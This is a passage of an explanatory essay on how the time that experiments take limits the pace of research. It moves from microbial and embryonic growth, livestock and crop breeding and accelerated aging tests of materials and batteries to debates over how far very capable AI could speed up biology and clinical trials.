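| Wheat, in the field | 1 year | 10 |
| Cattle | 2–2½ years | 4 or 5 |
| Apple tree, from seed | 5–8 years | 1 or 2 |
| Human | 25–30 years | 0 |

The bacterial figures overstate how many experiments can be done, because most experiments take many divisions. One cell has to double about 25 times to form a visible colony, which takes *E. coli* a little over eight hours. A microbiologist who spreads cells on a plate in the evening and picks colonies the next morning finishes one round a day, or 3,650 in ten years. *V. natriegens* needs about four hours, which would allow two rounds a day. It may be slower in practice. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium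 osmolality* reports that researchers have seen generation times under ten minutes mainly in rich broths and for short periods. Animal experiments can also take much longer than a generation, as in the three-year lifespan studies in mice.

### What sets the pace of growth?

*E. coli* can divide faster than it can copy its chromosome. Copying starts at one point and proceeds in both directions at about 1,000 DNA letters a second, so it takes about 40 minutes, according to *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024). The cell can still divide every 20 minutes because it starts each round of copying before the previous one is finished. McCarty suggests shrinking the genome so that *E. coli* can copy it sooner, but overlapping rounds may already have removed most of the limit that copying time places on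 division.

*V. natriegens* doesn't seem to owe its speed to copying its two chromosomes at once, since it still grew rapidly after Ramming and colleagues fused them. It may matter more that it has at least 13 sets of ribosomal RNA genes, compared with seven in *E. coli*, according to *Is faster always better?*. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, which have to double before the cell divides.

Animal embryos take longer because they must go through many steps in order. Mouse and human embryos go through the same early steps using largely the same genes, but the human embryo takes two to three times as long. One of these steps forms the segments that become the spine. In the cells that make these segments, the gene HES7 switches on and off in a regular cycle called the segmentation clock.

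Lázaro, Costanzo and colleagues (2023), in *A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals*, grew such cells from the stem cells of four species and compared them with earlier results from mice and humans. One cycle took 122 minutes in mouse cells, 153 in rabbit, 236 in rhinoceros, 238 in cattle, 322 in human and 388 in marmoset. Neither body size nor length of pregnancy explains this order. Marmosets, for example, are squirrel-sized monkeys but had the slowest cycle. Species with slower cycles also took longer to break down the HES7 protein and to process the gene's RNA. Mouse embryos with the human version of the gene kept a mouse-like cycle, so the gene's sequence is not responsible for the difference.

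Researchers disagree about whether metabolism, the rate at which cells use energy, explains these differences. Diaz-Cuadros, Miettinen and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic regulation of species-specific developmental rates*, found that mouse cells have a higher metabolic rate for their size than human cells. Slowing metabolism lengthened the human cycle from five hours to seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Life Tick?* (2023), and a bacterial enzyme that changed the cells' chemical balance shortened it. However, Lázaro and colleagues found no relationship between metabolic rate and cycle length across their six species. The six-species comparison is a stronger test of what makes species differ, because with only two species, anything that is higher in mice will appear to match their faster development. Metabolism can change the clock's speed, but it probably isn't the main reason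 human embryos develop slowly.

The evidence for protein turnover, the rate at which cells make and destroy proteins, is more consistent. *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors* (Nakanoh, Stamataki and colleagues, 2026) measured about 3,400 proteins found in both mice and humans, in cells about to become neurons. The human versions typically lasted about 1.5 times as long, and mouse cells made new protein about twice as fast.

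Nakanoh and colleagues then changed how fast cells break down proteins. When they made human cells produce more of a key part of the proteasome, the structure that breaks down most unwanted proteins, a larger share had become neurons by the sixth day. A drug that blocks the proteasome slowed mouse cells down. This result is harder to interpret because longer treatment harmed the cells, and any harm to a cell may slow it.

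### Can human neurons mature faster?

The gap between mice and people widens after neurons form. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024) put it at about tenfold in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*. Mouse neurons from the brain's outer layer take four weeks to mature when transplanted into a mouse brain, while human ones take nine months. Rats with a version of Parkinson's disease that were given dopamine-producing neurons recovered after four weeks with mouse cells, three months with pig cells and five months with human cells. The pace therefore depends mainly on the transplanted cells rather than the brain around them.

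This makes brain disease harder to study in human cells, because many disorders affect functions that only mature neurons have. Several teams have tried to shorten the wait, with some success.

Ciceri and colleagues found that many of the genes human neurons need when mature are partly blocked in young neurons, and that the block lifts slowly. For eight days, they treated the cells that give rise to neurons with a drug that inhibits EZH2, one of the proteins that maintain the block. On day 35, gene activity in the resulting neurons resembled that of untreated neurons on day 50. The treatment also switched on some genes that were not active in untreated neurons at either stage, so the treated neurons may not match older ones exactly.

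Hergenreder, Minotti and colleagues (2024), in *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons*, tested 2,688 compounds and combined four drugs into one treatment. More than 90% of treated neurons fired when stimulated, compared with fewer than 40% of untreated ones, though they recorded from only 11 cells in each group. Iwata, Casimir and colleagues, in *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development*, made human neurons mature weeks early by stimulating their mitochondria, which supply much of a cell's energy.

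A similar approach works in other tissues. Xu, Cho and colleagues (2025) disabled genes one at a time across the human genome to find those that slow development (*Genome-wide CRISPR screen identifies Menin and SUZ12 as regulators*). Drugs against the products of two groups of these genes made heart cells start beating by day 7 instead of around day 9. The drugs had little effect on the timing of mouse cells.

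Researchers can therefore speed up development, but saving two days in nine or 15 in 50 does not come close to closing a tenfold gap. These savings also come from cells in dishes, whereas the different processes in an embryo have to stay synchronized. *What does time mean in development?* describes how mouse embryos formed more segments, but smaller ones, when researchers sped up the segmentation clock. Warmth speeds up whole fish embryos, but Quanta Magazine reports that some of their tissues speed up more than others. A drug that made one human tissue develop twice as fast would probably be dangerous in a pregnancy, though it would be useful in a laboratory.

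### The breeder's equation

Breeders cannot do much about how fast a calf grows, but they can choose its parents earlier. The breeder's equation shows what they gain and lose by doing so:

gain per year = (i × r × σ) / L

Selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents are above average, in standard deviations. It is 2.06 if breeders use only the best 5% of candidates. Accuracy, r, is the correlation between an animal's estimated and true genetic merit. The genetic spread, σ, is the standard deviation of true merit in the population. The generation interval, L, is the average age of parents when the offspring that replace them are born.

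Bulls give no milk, so dairy breeders used to judge them by their daughters. A bull needed about a year to mature. His daughters were born nine months after mating, had their first calves at two and then had to be milked for most of a year. The best bulls were about seven years old by the time they had sons.

Suppose the genetic spread is 600 kg of milk a year and breeders use the best 5% of bulls. With daughters' records, an accuracy of 0.9 and an interval of seven years, the equation gives a gain of 159 kg a year. A DNA test on a calf might have an accuracy of only 0.7, but if it cuts the interval to 2.5 years, the gain rises to 346 kg. At that interval, the DNA test gives the larger gain as long as its accuracy is above 0.32. A real herd improves more slowly because half of its genes come from cows, and breeders have to keep most cows.

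### Genomic selection in dairy cattle

The DNA test works much like a surrogate endpoint. Statisticians estimate the effects of thousands of DNA markers from animals with both DNA results and milk records, then add up those effects for each newborn calf. The method could start quickly because breeders had already waited decades for the records. *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment* cites a calculation that, for a moderately heritable trait, about 2,000 animals with records of their own are enough to match the progress of the old method if DNA testing halves the generation interval.

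*Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that the first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009, and that within a few years most matings used bulls that had no records from daughters. Nine years after adoption, the average age of the fathers of bulls had fallen from seven years to less than 2.5, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. That age cannot fall much further, because a bull mated at one year old is about 21 months old when his first calves are born.

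In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) measured the gain in France by comparing bulls from three breeds before and after genomic selection.

| Breed | Generation interval shortened by a factor of | Rise in yearly genetic gain | Change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50% | −12% |
| Normande | 1.9 | 71% | −10% |
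| Holstein | 2 | 33% | −33% |

The last column follows from the other two. Each generation brought less progress than before, as expected from a less accurate test, but shorter generations more than made up for this. This compares two periods, so other changes in breeding may have contributed.

Faster generations can also use up genetic variety sooner. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient in North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. This coefficient is roughly the share of the genome where an animal inherited the same stretch of DNA from both parents. In simple theory, this increase reduces the genetic spread in the equation by only about 2%, but inbreeding also tends to lower fertility and health.

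### Speed breeding and the field trials that remain

Crop breeders can shorten each generation. Speed breeding keeps wheat or barley under lights for 22 hours a day, which makes the plants flower early. Breeders harvest the seeds before they are fully ripe and sow one from each plant. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* reports that this gives up to six generations a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. Soybean needs short days to flower, so growers have to wait until it has flowered before lengthening the days, but one method that does this reportedly also reaches six generations a year.

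Breeders need these generations to make a new variety uniform. When they cross two wheat lines, the offspring carry two different versions of every gene that differs between the parents. Each round of self-pollination halves the number of such genes, so seven rounds leave less than 1% of them. The seeds will reliably grow into plants like their parent only after that.

A new variety usually takes eight to ten years from first cross to release, according to *Novel Plant Breeding Techniques Shake Hands with Cereals to Increase Production*. Speed breeding shortens only part of that time. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes a program of eight generations, normally one a year. Speed breeding fits the first four into one year, but the last four still take a year each, so the total falls from eight years to five, a 1.6-fold speedup that matches Amdahl's formula.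 Even if the first four generations took no time, the program would be only twice as fast. A Korean wheat system described in *Acceleration of wheat breeding* cut breeding time by more than half, but it allowed for only one or two field tests.

Breeders still run field trials over several seasons because they can learn little about farm yield from a plant in a lit chamber. They need enough seed to sow whole plots, and they need to see how those plots do in real droughts, diseases and cold springs. Planting more plots cannot replace testing over more years. Suppose a new wheat yields 0.2 tonnes per hectare more than the old one on average, but weather makes that advantage vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes. Even if breeders measured the advantage perfectly at 100 farms in a region, the new wheat would have a 25% chance of doing worse than the old one in a single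 season. That chance falls to 12% when the results are averaged over three seasons, and to 7% over five.

Breeders can get some of this information sooner by testing in several climates or by growing a second crop each year in the other hemisphere. These trials show how the wheat performs in different weather, but not how often farmers at home will get each kind of weather.

### Gene editing and breeding in a dish

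Gene editing can remove cycles of crossing. To move one useful gene into a good breed, breeders normally cross the breed with an animal that has the gene, then repeatedly cross the offspring back to the good breed. Each backcross halves the unwanted DNA on average, so six of them leave about 0.8%. In cattle, that takes well over ten years. The US company Recombinetics instead edited the natural hornless variant directly into cells from dairy cattle, and calves cloned from those cells were born without horns in 2015.

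Those calves still needed a normal pregnancy and had to grow up before they could breed. Checking the edit also took time. In 2019 FDA scientists reported that the cattle carried bacterial DNA that the editing process had inserted by accident. Editing works best for traits that depend on one or a few known genes. Milk yield depends on thousands of small genetic differences, so breeders still have to select for it.

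Genetic engineering can also shorten the growing time of fruit trees. German researchers gave apple seedlings a birch gene that triggers flowering, and they flowered within months instead of years. Breeders can cross such trees quickly, then keep only the seedlings in the last generation that did not inherit the birch gene.

Some researchers propose breeding livestock without growing any animals between generations. They would turn stem cells from a cattle embryo into eggs and sperm, fertilize the eggs, choose the best embryos by DNA test and start again with stem cells from those embryos. If each round took six months and the DNA test had an accuracy of 0.5, the equation would give 1,236 kg of milk a year, more than three times as much as genomic selection in the earlier example.

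That is optimistic, because a DNA test becomes less accurate as the embryos become less like the cows whose records it is based on. New records would take about three and a half years: nine months of pregnancy, two years until a cow's first calf and ten months of milking. A program could go through seven rounds before anyone learned whether the first had worked.

The laboratory methods are not ready either. In 2016 Orie Hikabe, Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish, but only a few percent of the resulting embryos became pups. At the start of 2026, breeding cattle this way was still a proposal.

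Human cells are slower here too. In 2018 Chika Yamashiro and colleagues needed about four months to turn human stem cells into forerunners of eggs, even though they grew the cells among mouse ovary cells. In September 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and making it discard half its chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilized eggs developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed using lab-made eggs and sperm to select human embryos repeatedly. There are ethical objections to this, and it would also take about 20 years to find out what kind of adults the embryos became.

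### When the generations are the result

Dairy breeders would skip the generations between today's cows and better ones if they could, but evolution researchers need those generations because they study what happens during them.

On February 24, 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of *E. coli* in flasks with a little glucose. Every day since, apart from interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, then run out of glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. The laboratory freezes samples every 75 days, or 500 generations, as Fox and Lenski (2015) describe in *From Here to Eternity*. The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment, according to *The stagnation paradox*. That many human generations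 would take about two million years.

To measure progress, researchers thaw the ancestor, mix it with its descendants and see which multiplies more in a day. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that the bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected them to stop improving after a few thousand. A two-year experiment would have been too short to settle the question.

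After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another ingredient in the flasks, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Running 120 populations for a year and a half would have produced as many generations in total, but probably not this result. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted the population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after about generation 20,000, so an earlier mutation had probably made it possible.

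*E. coli* could in principle go through 72 generations a day, more than ten times as many as in Lenski's flasks. But it would need rich food and constant dilution, and bacteria that never starved would evolve differently. The frozen samples save more time, because a researcher who wants to know what happens after generation 20,000 can thaw bacteria from that generation and start there, in as many flasks as the laboratory can hold.

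## How far can the aging of materials be sped up and extrapolated?

Engineers can often make a material age fifty times as fast as it would in normal use, whereas breeders cannot speed up a calf's growth that much. In accelerated testing, engineers raise the temperature, humidity, load or voltage above normal levels, record when samples fail, and use a model to project how long the product would last in ordinary conditions. The acceleration factor is how many times faster the product fails in the test than in use, so testing a fifty-year water pipe in one year requires a factor of 50.

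The safest way to accelerate a test is to cut out idle time. A family that washes four one-hour loads a week runs its machine for 2,080 hours in ten years, and a laboratory can run the same loads back to back in about three months. The motor does the same work, so the engineer needs no theory to interpret the result. But the rubber seals have aged by only three months. To make them age faster, the engineer has to change the test conditions, and then needs a model to interpret the result.

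### The Arrhenius equation

Most chemical reactions go faster when they are hotter. The Arrhenius equation describes how much faster, and *Accelerated Life Testing* gives the acceleration factor that follows from it:

AF = exp[(E<sub>a</sub>/k)(1/T<sub>use</sub> − 1/T<sub>test</sub>)]

AF is the acceleration factor, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. E<sub>a</sub> is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react, in electronvolts (eV). k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. T<sub>use</sub> and T<sub>test</sub> are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

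Suppose an electronic part normally runs at 55°C and engineers test it at 125°C.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time at 55°C that 1,000 test hours represent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |

A change of 0.1 eV in the activation energy changes the predicted life almost twofold. Engineers sometimes take the activation energy from earlier work on similar parts, and ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* warns that the assumed value alone then determines the acceleration factor.

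Engineers can instead measure the activation energy by testing at two temperatures. If it is 0.7 eV, parts last 2.9 times as long at 105°C as at 125°C. If it is 0.8 eV, they last 3.4 times as long. An engineer who measures a ratio of 3.4 when the true ratio is 2.9 has made an error of only 17%, but will predict nearly twice the true life at 55°C. Testing more parts reduces the random error. Testing closer to normal conditions also makes the forecast more reliable, but it takes longer, because parts with an activation energy of 0.7 eV last almost ten times as long at 85°C as at 125°C.

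Other models cover humidity, temperature cycling and voltage. Peck's model, for electronics in damp air, multiplies the Arrhenius factor by the ratio of test humidity to normal humidity, raised to a power. With a power of 3, a typical value, going from 50% to 85% relative humidity makes parts fail about five times as fast at the same temperature. The Coffin–Manson model covers metal that cracks under the strain of repeated heating and cooling. The number of cycles the metal survives falls as a power of the temperature swing. With a power of 2, which is roughly right for some solders, doubling the swing cuts that number to a quarter. A review by Escobar and Meeker (2007) also covers inverse power models, which engineers often use for voltage. With a power of 10, raising the voltage by 10% makes insulation fail about 2.6 times as fast.

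### Why a projection can be wrong

All these models assume that the product fails in the same way in the test as in use, which may not be true if several processes are at work. Suppose a part fails after 1,000 hours at 125°C because its plastic breaks down, a reaction with an activation energy of 1 eV. Its metal contacts are also corroding, with an activation energy of 0.4 eV, but they would last 5,000 hours at that temperature. Engineers who see only the broken plastic would predict a life of 57 years at 55°C. Corrosion would destroy the part in about seven years, because cooling slows corrosion much less than it slows the breakdown of the plastic. Testing another thousand parts at 125°C would not help, since the plastic would fail first in those too.

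High stress can also cause damage that would never happen in normal use, which makes a product look worse than it is. In *A decade of insights*, for example, Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025) expect that above about 60°C, the liquid inside lithium-ion batteries decomposes and the structure of the positive electrode degrades. Charging these batteries at low temperatures can also deposit lithium metal inside them, so below a certain temperature they age faster as they get colder, and no single activation energy fits the whole temperature range.

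A material may also change state between the two temperatures. A hard plastic turns rubbery above its glass transition temperature, and water and oxygen then usually move through it much faster. Engineers who test it above that temperature are in effect testing a different material. Drug makers have a simpler version of this problem because they normally test products meant for room temperature at 40°C, which softens a suppository designed to melt at 37°C. ICH, the international body that writes guidelines for drug regulators, does not count this softening as a significant change in its 2025 draft on stability testing if the company has clearly shown the melting point.

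### Solar panels that passed their tests

The backsheet of a solar panel is the plastic layer that keeps water out and insulates the back. Around 2010, many manufacturers used backsheets made of polyamide, a family of plastics that includes nylon. Panels with these backsheets passed the standard tests, but after some years outdoors the plastic cracked, sometimes all the way through, which is a serious electrical hazard. Manufacturers had put one such backsheet into more than 12 gigawatts of panels. The backsheet's maker went bankrupt, so others had to pay to replace panels.

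Researchers cited in pv magazine's *Casting light on backsheet degradation* (2020) attributed the cracking to chemical damage and crystals forming in the plastic, along with strain from daily heating and cooling. According to *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures*, conventional tests missed the problem because they lacked the right combination or order of stresses. If ultraviolet light has to make the plastic brittle before temperature swings can crack it, a panel exposed to only one of these stresses will survive.

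Laboratories have since reproduced the cracks by combining stresses or applying them in sequence. Kiwa PVEL's *Backsheet Durability Sequence* describes a test that puts each panel through three rounds of ultraviolet light, temperature cycles, and cycles of humidity and freezing. Inspectors look for tiny cracks under magnification instead of relying on the usual check for leaking current, because visibly cracked panels from the field have passed that check.

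The better test takes longer because a laboratory has to put the same panel through each step in turn, whereas it can expose different panels to light, heat and damp at the same time. PVEL's *Accelerated Testing Reproducing Backsheet Field Observations* (2019) gives about nine months for the original sequence and mentions work on a shorter one. Nine months is still much less than the years the cracks took to appear outdoors. However, researchers designed these tests after seeing the failures, and a new plastic could crack for some other reason that requires a different sequence.

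One standard test for LED bulbs keeps them on continuously, whereas people switch them on and off. When the Lighting Research Center switched LED bulbs on and off repeatedly, most failures were at the solder joints, and bigger temperature swings made the bulbs fail sooner. Leaving the bulbs hot for longer had a different effect at the largest swing than at the smaller ones, so the results at the largest swing could not simply be scaled down.

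### How standards limit extrapolation

Some industries limit how far a company may project beyond its data, usually to much less than the factor of 78 in the Arrhenius example.

LEDs usually dim before they burn out, so manufacturers often define an LED's life as the time until it gives 70% of its original light. TM-21, the American standard for projecting this life from shorter tests, limits projections to six times the length of the test. The US Department of Energy's *IESNA LM-80-08 and TM-21-11* gives the example of a 6,000-hour test, which takes a little over eight months and supports claims of up to 36,000 hours. A claim of 100,000 hours would need almost two years of testing.

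The limit is useful because a one-point measurement error can shift a long forecast by tens of thousands of hours. Suppose an LED is measured to lose 3% of its light in 6,000 hours and keeps fading at the same proportional rate. It would reach 70% of its original brightness after about 70,000 hours. If the true loss was 4%, it would get there after about 52,000 hours, and if it was 2%, after about 106,000. In all three cases, it would still be above 70% at 36,000 hours.

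According to an article in LEDs Magazine, many companies ignored the rule even though the standard repeats it nine times. Even companies that follow it project only the fading of the LED. The US Department of Energy calls these projections best-case estimates for a complete light, because the light's power supply or wiring may fail first.

Rules for drugs are stricter. If a room-temperature drug has hardly changed in either normal or accelerated storage, ICH's draft lets the company claim a shelf life of up to twice the period covered by its real-time data, but no more than 12 months beyond it. One year of data supports a two-year shelf life, and two years of data support three. For a refrigerated drug, the limits are one and a half times the period covered and six extra months. The company has to check any projected shelf life against real-time data as they arrive. The draft also allows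 for longer projections from more elaborate models.

The shelf life of biological drugs, such as antibodies, usually cannot be extrapolated. Many simple chemical drugs break down at a steady rate, but regulators cannot assume that a large protein will. The draft asks for data covering the whole proposed shelf life, from three batches, unless the company can justify something else. RAPS (2025) reported that makers of generic drugs wanted this clarified. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that the final version came out on November 26, 2026, with several changes from the draft.

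These limits rarely need to delay patients' access to a drug. Companies can store samples while their trials are running, then start selling the drug with a short shelf life and extend it later.

Operators of nuclear reactors also collect evidence while the product is in use. Neutrons from the core slowly make the steel of the reactor vessel brittle, and replacing the vessel is rarely practical. Before the reactor starts, the operator places capsules containing samples of the same steel inside the vessel, closer to the core than the wall is, so the samples receive neutrons faster than the wall does, often up to three times as fast. At twice the rate, samples removed after 20 years show roughly what the wall will be like after 40. Technicians break the samples to measure their brittleness, and the results help determine safe temperatures and pressures for the vessel.

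A research reactor could deliver the same dose of neutrons in months, but steel can respond differently to a dose delivered that quickly, because some of the damage depends on atoms slowly forming clusters. Samples inside the power reactor take longer to reach that dose, but they age in conditions much closer to those of the wall.

### Predicting how many cycles a battery will last

Another way to save time is to test a product under normal conditions for only the early part of its life and forecast the rest. Researchers have done this most successfully with the cycle life of lithium-ion batteries. Cycle life is the number of times a battery can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to a set level, often 80% of the original.

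In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues trained a model on 124 battery cells of one commercial type, charged in different ways. The model predicted cycle life with an error of about 9% from the first 100 cycles, before most cells had lost noticeable capacity. Small changes in the voltage curve during discharge revealed damage that did not yet show up in the capacity. According to Lab Manager's *Team Predicts the Useful Life of Batteries with Data and AI*, five cycles were enough to sort cells into long-lived and short-lived with 95% accuracy.

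Peter Attia and colleagues used such predictions in 2020 to search for a way to charge batteries in ten minutes without wearing them out quickly. They had 224 charging schedules to choose from, and after each round of short tests, a program used the predicted lifetimes to pick the next schedules to try. The search took 16 days. The team estimated that testing every schedule until the batteries failed would have taken more than 500 days.

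Both studies tested their models on cells like those they were trained on, but a company developing a new battery has no such cells to train on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained their system only on public data from small cylindrical cells, then tested it on 123 much larger flat cells of eight types from Farasis Energy, a battery maker that took part in the research.

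The system first uses a physical model to estimate 14 properties of each new cell, such as how quickly lithium moves through its electrodes, and how they change over the first 50 cycles. It then predicts the cell's cycle life from how those properties related to lifetime in the older batteries. Finally, it uses these predictions to estimate the lives of other cells without testing them. The University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026) describes this step as predicting the life of prototypes that nobody has built.

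Zhang and colleagues divided the cells into 37 groups by type and operating conditions, and predicted each group's average life with an average error of 7.2%, using early data from only 26 of the groups. For the 11 groups the system never tested, the average percentage error was only slightly higher, at 7.4%, but some misses were much larger in absolute terms. The typical error, weighted toward large misses, was 142 cycles for those groups and 56 for the others.

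The evaluation took an estimated 33 days instead of 1,333, about 40 times as fast. The longest-lived cells lasted 1,700 cycles, which would have taken about three years at the roughly 1.5 cycles a day these figures imply. An error of 7% is small enough to reject a poor design early, though a car maker setting a warranty would probably want more certainty. As with a surrogate endpoint, researchers had to wait for the true outcomes before they could check the predictions. The test cells came from five years of development and testing.

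Newer results are hard to rank because researchers predict different things. Patel, Rao and Ayhan (2026), in *A Hybrid State Space-Attention Architecture for Forecasting the Trajectories of Battery Degradation*, forecast a battery's capacity over its whole life from its first cycles. Their average error was 2.25% for lithium-ion batteries, 0.95% for sodium-ion and 7.19% for zinc-ion. These are errors in capacity, and a small error in capacity can mean a much larger error in lifetime. If a battery loses 20% of its capacity evenly over 1,000 cycles, misjudging its capacity by 2 percentage points means misjudging its life by 100 cycles, or 10%. Berkeley Lab's *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* reports an error below 6% in predicting how much energy an aging battery will hold. That team saved time mainly by choosing which tests to run, which reduced the number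 it needed.

Even studies of cycle life use different end points. Zhang and colleagues counted a battery as finished at 90% of its original capacity. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), which describes a general model for predicting cycle life from up to 100 cycles, uses the more common 80%. The PBT paper also lists ten factors that affect how batteries age, including their materials, manufacturer, temperature and first charge. A forecast that works for one combination of these factors may fail for another, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting remains difficult for new chemistries with little data.

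### Batteries that age while nobody uses them

A battery also loses capacity while it sits unused, which engineers call calendar aging. Cars spend about 90% of their time parked. Suppose an electric car with a range of 400 km covers 15,000 km a year. In ten years it uses the equivalent of 375 full charges. A laboratory can run those in about eight months at 1.5 cycles a day, but its battery will then have had only eight months of calendar aging instead of ten years.

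Lam and colleagues have some of the best evidence on whether this process can be sped up. They stored 232 commercial battery cells of eight types at temperatures from 24°C to 85°C, some for as long as 13 years, and measured their capacity at intervals, so they could compare forecasts with what happened.

Forecasts from high-temperature tests were often wrong by years. The Arrhenius equation, fitted to results at 45°C and 60°C, predicted that one type of Panasonic cell, stored half charged at 24°C, would lose a tenth of its capacity in 128 weeks. It took 231 weeks. The equation worked well for one of the other types, but only storing the cells at room temperature could have shown which one. Two similar cells from the same manufacturer could respond quite differently to heat.

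Forecasting from early data did not save much time either. Much of the loss comes from a film that grows on the negative electrode and uses up lithium. In the standard theory, growth slows as the film thickens, and the lost capacity rises with the square root of time. More generally:

capacity lost = a × t<sup>b</sup>

Here t is the storage time, a sets the overall rate, and b is 0.5 in the standard theory. A cell that loses 5% in two years will have lost 10% after eight years if b is 0.5, but after four if b is 1. Lam and colleagues found that b varied widely between cells, even though all of them had graphite negative electrodes.

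They then fitted the formula to each cell stored at 24°C, using more and more of its data, to see when the forecast became reliable. For one cell, the predicted life was at first more than two years too short and later four years too long. To predict 90% of the cells' lifetimes to within half a year, the researchers needed almost five years of data, or about 90% of the time the cells lasted. Testing more cells would not have fixed this, because the errors came largely from a formula that did not describe how the cells aged.

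A better model might need less data, and researchers can test one on these cells without waiting another 13 years. But even similar cells from one manufacturer aged differently, so a model that fits all eight types could still be wrong about a battery with new materials. Checking it would mean storing that battery at room temperature for years.

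## How much could very capable AI shorten the whole process?

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when nobody has to wait for an experiment. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. A computer can check a proof once it is in a suitable form, so the time between attempts depends almost entirely on how fast the AI works.

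A biologist with very capable AI would still have to wait for cells to divide and patients to recover. People disagree about how much of biology's slowness comes from these waits and how much comes from a shortage of good ideas.

### A century of biology in ten years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory robots and people.

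Amodei bases the tenfold speedup on major discoveries, often new tools such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks that about one such discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology, and that better researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

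CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems, because for much of that time nobody knew what it did in bacteria. Researchers worked it out after noticing that some of the CRISPR DNA matched DNA from viruses, but databases held few virus sequences before the early 2000s. A smarter scientist might have sequenced the right viruses earlier, but could not have found the match without those sequences.

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup, because he thinks experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn things they can't deduce. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. Those views are consistent if the limit is how long each experiment takes rather than how many can run at once.

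Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work and so need large studies. COVID-19 vaccines worked very well and took about nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. For a very effective drug, he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic.

Two months would not even have covered the safety follow-up that the FDA required. A year is plausible for a vaccine against a common illness that develops within days, but not for a drug that prevents dementia in healthy 60-year-olds, however well it works, because hardly any of them would develop dementia in the first year without it. Amodei accepts this for aging, writing that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone yet knowing that it had.

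### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Teslo quotes Amodei as saying in a 2026 interview that trials might take one year. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The error doesn't affect the argument much, since Amodei's 2024 essay gives a similar figure for drugs that work very well.

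Teslo mainly objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and AI could change that by designing better ones. But even if a company were certain its drug worked, it would still have to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for the endpoint. Teslo is right about slow endpoints and paperwork, but less convincing about recruitment, because a trial of a drug with a large effect needs fewer people.

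Teslo also doubts that AI can design drugs that are almost certain to succeed without much more data from people. Most AI systems for drug discovery learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, which often respond to drugs differently than people do. The missing data have to come from trials, especially the small early ones that companies run to learn how a drug behaves, so better AI depends partly on faster trials. Teslo suggests copying Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders said informally that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American sites do.

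If trials stay slow, AI may help with some diseases much more than others. According to the 2015 cancer study that Teslo cites, the FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half of those in solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Companies with many promising AI-designed drugs would probably start with diseases whose trials give quick results, so aging would be among the last conditions they tried to treat.

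One reader objected on the website of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's article, that Amodei has a different kind of AI in mind. An AI as capable as the best researchers might invent much faster ways to test drugs, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. The reader argued that if such a method gave answers 100 times faster than trials and its results carried over to people 99% of the time, the remaining trials might take only a couple of years.

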